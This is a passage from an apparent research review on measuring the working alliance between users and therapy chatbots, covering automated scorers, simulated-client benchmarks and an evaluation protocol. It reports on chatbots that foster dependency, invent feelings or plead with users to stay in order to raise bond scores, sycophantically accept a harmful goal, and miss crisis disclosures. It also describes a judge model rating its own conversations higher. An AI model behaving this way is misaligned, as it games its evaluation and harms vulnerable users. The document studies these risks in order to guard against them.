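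Coders agree less about exactly when a rupture happens. In *A topological data analysis method for revealing dynamic changes in psychotherapy microprocesses*, four trained coders rated therapy in 30-second segments instead of the usual five-minute ones. Agreement was 0.60 for confrontation and 0.50 for withdrawal. This is a drawback for developers, who want to know which reply caused a rupture, and it is greatest for withdrawal, the kind of rupture users are least likely to complain about.

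Coding also takes a lot of time. The three coders in *The complexity of interpersonal physiology during rupture and repair episodes* each had about 50 hours of training, then met weekly for three months to rate sessions together before they started coding for the study. A developer could check a few hundred conversations this way, but not millions.

Chatbot transcripts lack the tone of voice and facial expressions that therapists use to detect withdrawal, but they do have exact times. A coder who sees only the words "thanks, I'll try that" may find nothing wrong. If the coder also sees that the user closed the app within three seconds and stayed away for a month, the coder has some reason for doubt. Developers should give coders this information, though people also close apps for unrelated reasons.

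### Scores from language models

Lin, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2024) tried to automate coding in *COMPASS*. Their program represents the meaning of each remark in a session, and of each of the 36 statements in the full Working Alliance Inventory, as a list of numbers. It then calculates how similar the remark is to each statement and combines the similarities into scores for goals, tasks and bond. In one of their examples, a client's remark about feeling "really understood and supported" scores 1.41 for bond, −0.76 for tasks and −0.66 for goals.

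A remark can be similar in meaning to a statement and still contradict it, as "I don't trust you" contradicts "I trust you." Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the program may not distinguish a contradictory remark from an unrelated one. They believe their method handles negation well enough, but they had no alliance ratings from the patients to test this against.

Researchers tested whether alliance scores helped to sort more than 950 therapy sessions by diagnosis. The best version of the classifier was right 46% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among the four diagnoses. But the same classifier reached 44.3% without alliance scores, using only the general meaning of what patients said, so the scores added less than two percentage points. Predicting a diagnosis is also a strange way to test a measure of alliance. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Supervision and Training of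 Psychologists*, a scoping review, notes that such scores do not directly show that anyone manages an alliance better.

*CARE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made the more relevant comparison, with clients' own ratings. It used 793 text-based counselling sessions from a Chinese platform, and the 82 clients filled in the WAI-SR after each one. GPT-4o drafted a reason for every rating, two experienced counsellors corrected the drafts, and the team trained a small language model on the resulting 9,516 explanations. They tested the model only on clients whose sessions were not in its training data.

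| Who estimated the client's rating | Goals | Tasks | Bond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The client's own counsellor | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o, without special training | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| CARE | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

These are correlations with what clients reported. CARE's ratings matched clients' reports more closely than those of the counsellors who had held the conversations, but its correlation of 0.46 for bond accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in clients' bond scores.

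CARE is better at ranking sessions than at estimating their scores. Its average squared error was 1.00 for goals, 1.05 for tasks and 0.70 for bond. Judging by the spread of the clients' ratings, giving every session the average score would produce errors of about 1.04, 1.12 and 0.86. An average CARE score for a model's conversations therefore isn't a reliable estimate of the score its users would have given.

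CARE's mistakes are also worrying. One client fell asleep and arrived ten minutes late, apologised, thanked the counsellor for waiting, and later stopped answering for a while. The client rated the bond 1.25 out of 5, but CARE predicted 4.25. Its explanation cited the client's friendly words and the counsellor's patience. The client seems to have withdrawn while staying polite, a pattern that human therapists also miss. A scorer that gives credit for patience would give it to every chatbot, since chatbots don't get impatient.

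Li and colleagues also used CARE to look for patterns in 300 other sessions. When counsellors challenged clients and the clients responded well, predicted alliance was higher, especially for tasks. Support made no significant difference, even when clients responded well. This would be useful evidence against constantly agreeing with clients if the clients had rated the alliance themselves. But the scores came from CARE, so the pattern may partly reflect what CARE learned to score highly.

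Nobody appears to have tested CARE on conversations with chatbots, and other automatic scorers may be even easier for a chatbot to do well on. *Automated Working Alliance Assessment in Psychological Counseling Using Gemini and XGBoost* combines the content of a session with measures of style based on research into how closely two speakers' word use matches, and a chatbot can match a user's style without helping them.

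### Simulated clients

Before anyone confides in a model, a developer can test it by having another model play the client. *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) used 50 patient profiles, built by combining traits from a large pool and having GPT-5 write a life history leading up to each patient's symptoms. Clinical psychologists helped design the instructions. Each tested model exchanged 20 messages with every patient. A judge model then scored each whole conversation from 1 to 6 on five scales, including one for the therapeutic relationship. The lead researchers work for Sword Health, a company that sells digital care.

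All 12 models averaged below 4 overall, and the best score for the relationship was 4.03. Scores fell when conversations ran to 40 messages. Developers have since replaced many of these models, so the method is now more interesting than the ranking. One psychologist who read the conversations thought most of them fostered dependency, because the model supplied every solution without first asking the patient for ideas.

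Pombal and colleagues checked the judge against four psychologists, who scored 60 conversations. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two raters put the conversations in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The judge's agreement with individual psychologists ranged from 0.16 to 0.42, while the psychologists' agreement with one another ranged from 0.12 to 0.39. The judge therefore agreed with the psychologists about as well as they agreed with one another, but they didn't agree much about which conversations were better. When two models had talked to the same patient, the judge preferred the same one as the average psychologist 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

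Averaging over many conversations makes the results steadier. When Pombal and colleagues changed the judge or the model playing the patient, 86% to 91% of model pairs stayed in the same order. But when GPT-5 was the judge, in 72% of cases it ranked its own conversations higher than the usual judge had, so developers shouldn't use a model to grade itself.

The simulated patients are the weaker part of the test. One psychologist found them "too easy to work with", because they shared information quickly and accepted suggestions at once. Another wasn't sure that any conversation had contained a big rupture. ALLY does write ruptures into its simulated clients, but its counsellor looks for the same signs that the clients have been told to show. A simulated client also can't become lonely or withdraw from friends, so a simulation can only test how a model behaves towards someone who seems attached.

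### Why bond should not be the target

If a developer rewarded a model for high bond scores, the easiest way to raise those scores might be to make the model more relationship-seeking. In the British trial, relationship-seeking models increased users' sense of connection and their separation distress, with no detectable benefit to emotional health.

Some questionnaires directly reward a chatbot for expressing feelings. In *Preference Tree Optimization* (2026), a language model grades a therapist model on 13 statements under the heading of working alliance, including "The therapist shared its feelings with me" and "The therapist let me know when it was happy or sad". A chatbot could gain points just by making up feelings. None of the 13 statements is about goals or tasks.

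Even a better questionnaire can select for the wrong thing when a developer tests many versions and keeps the highest scorer. Suppose versions differ in bond for two unrelated reasons. Differences in how useful they are have a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and differences in how relationship-seeking they are have one of 0.2. Relationship-seeking then accounts for

0.2² / (0.1² + 0.2²) = 80%

of the variation in bond scores. If both follow a bell curve and the winning version is 0.3 points above average, about 0.24 of that advantage will typically come from relationship-seeking and only 0.06 from usefulness. The developer may never have intended to make anyone dependent.

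A high alliance score wouldn't give much warning of dependence, because even in human therapy, patients' preoccupation with their therapist correlates little with alliance. Some of the Reddit users in Aghakhani and Rezapour's study described both a strong bond and dependence. Bond and loneliness can also rise together. Among the 53 people who kept using Clare for four weeks, the average bond score rose from 3.39 to 3.60 and loneliness rose slightly. This doesn't show that Clare made anyone lonelier, because the change in bond could be due to chance, distress fell over the same period, and there was no comparison group.

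The best argument for treating bond as a target is that people won't try a difficult exercise for a chatbot they dislike, and patients with a weak alliance are more likely to drop out of therapy. This is a good reason to investigate when bond is very low, since the model may be too cold, but not to keep raising bond once users are comfortable enough to do the work.

Agreement on goals and tasks is a safer target, though a sycophantic model could also raise those scores by accepting whatever goal the user proposes. A man who wants help checking his girlfriend's phone every night might report perfect agreement with a model that helps him. Safety also needs its own test, because people may confide more in a chatbot that misses the most serious things they tell it. Cheng (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Support University Counseling?*, randomly assigned 388 Chinese students to a counselling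 chatbot or to standard mental health information. The chatbot increased perceived alliance and willingness to disclose, but its recognition of crisis-level disclosures was more limited.

Developers should measure alliance alongside separation distress, reliance, time with other people and wellbeing. People also miss good therapists, so separation distress alone isn't a sign of harm. The distress is more worrying if a user also finds the chatbot hard to stop using, sees less of her friends and feels no better.

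### An invented comparison of two versions

Suppose a developer compares two versions of a model, A and B. All the figures in this example are invented except the correlation of 0.278 from human therapy and the dropout rate from the study of Clare. Users give A an average alliance score of 3.9 and B an average of 3.7, with a standard deviation of 0.8:

d = (3.9 − 3.7) / 0.8 = 0.25

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this size at the usual 5% level, the developer needs

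2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.25² ≈ 251

users for each version, where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. That is the number who finish. If only 15% stayed for four weeks, as with Clare, about 1,650 people would have to start on each version, and those who stayed might be unusual.

The difference would probably matter very little to users' health. Even if the whole correlation between alliance and outcome in human therapy were causal and applied to chatbots, A's advantage would improve outcomes by only

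0.25 × 0.278 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

Detecting an improvement that small would take about 3,250 users per version. A developer could easily prove that version A has the better alliance score without knowing whether it helps people more.

Suppose 1,000 users of each version complete a fuller set of measures after eight weeks. The last column gives the difference between versions, measured in standard deviations, with a margin of error of about ±0.09.

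| Measure | Version A | Version B | A minus B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goals (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 3.7 | – |
| Tasks (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.7 | – |
| Bond (1 to 5) | 4.4 | 3.7 | – |
| Separation distress (0 to 100) | 46 | 40 | +0.20 |
| Reliance (1 to 5) | 2.35 | 2.20 | +0.15 |
| Days a week with friends or family | 3.0 | 3.3 | −0.15 |
| Wellbeing (0 to 100) | 61 | 61 | 0.00 |

Version A's better alliance score comes entirely from bond. Before seeing any results, the developer wrote down a rule for choosing between the versions. The developer rejects a version if reliance is at least 0.1 standard deviations higher than with the other version, or time with people is at least 0.1 lower, unless wellbeing is at least 0.1 better. If both versions pass, the developer chooses the one with better wellbeing and uses the goal and task scores to break a tie. The bond score matters only if it falls below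 3.0, in which case clinicians check whether the model is too cold. If both versions fail, the developer keeps its current model.

B is the better choice because A's users rely more on the model and see people less, without feeling any better. B's bond score of 3.7 is well above the minimum, so nothing suggests that B is cold. A developer who had looked only at the alliance score would have released A.

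If the two versions were identical, the rule would still reject one of them about 5% of the time by chance. It would detect a true difference of 0.15 in reliance about 87% of the time. The threshold of 0.1 is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, and users and clinicians should help to set it. The rule makes an exception when a little more reliance comes with a large gain in wellbeing, because someone might reasonably accept that trade.

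### A feasible protocol

Before release, the developer would test the new version and the current one in conversations of at least 40 messages with a few hundred simulated users. Some should thank the model for an exercise they don't intend to do. Others should grow attached, try to say goodbye, or object to a reasonable suggestion. Many should have no problem with the model, so that the developer can measure how often it detects ruptures that aren't there. Researchers could base the user profiles on real conversations, with the participants' consent, which might make the simulated users less cooperative than MindEval's patients.

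Judge models from at least two other developers would then count specific behaviours, such as claiming to have feelings, pleading with users to stay, giving in immediately to any objection, and replying coldly to personal remarks. These counts are more useful at this stage than a predicted alliance score because a reader can check each one against the transcript. A version that pleads with users to stay should not advance to the next stage of testing.

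The next step is to follow a panel of consenting adults for eight weeks. The developer would randomly assign them to use the new version, the current version or neither. The third group would show whether using either version makes people lonelier. Participants would answer questionnaires at the start and in weeks 1, 4 and 8, on a separate website so that the chatbot doesn't collect its own ratings. Researchers would keep surveying participants who stopped using the chatbot.

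The questionnaires would cover goals, tasks and bond for those with a chatbot, and reliance, wellbeing and loneliness for everyone. On a few random evenings, researchers could text participants to ask whom they had spent time with that day, which is easier to answer accurately than a question about the past month. In week 6, chatbot users would take a three-day break from the chatbot, with several days' notice and a person to contact if they struggled. Afterwards, they would report how much they had missed it and whether they had switched to another without minding, which would be evidence against attachment to the original.

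Clinicians would read about 200 of the panel's conversations without knowing which version had produced them. Half would be chosen at random, and the rest would come from people whose reliance had risen, who had mentioned a crisis, or who had left suddenly. Two readers per conversation, at 20 minutes each, would need roughly 130 hours in total, plus training in the 3RS.

They would look for withdrawals that users hadn't reported, and check whether the model had found out what was wrong or just apologised and moved on. They would also check every reply to a possible crisis, because an average score can hide one dangerous answer. Researchers would then compare the clinicians' codes and the users' ratings with the output of an automatic scorer such as CARE. If the scorer rated people like the client who fell asleep as having a good bond, the developer shouldn't use it to monitor everyone else.
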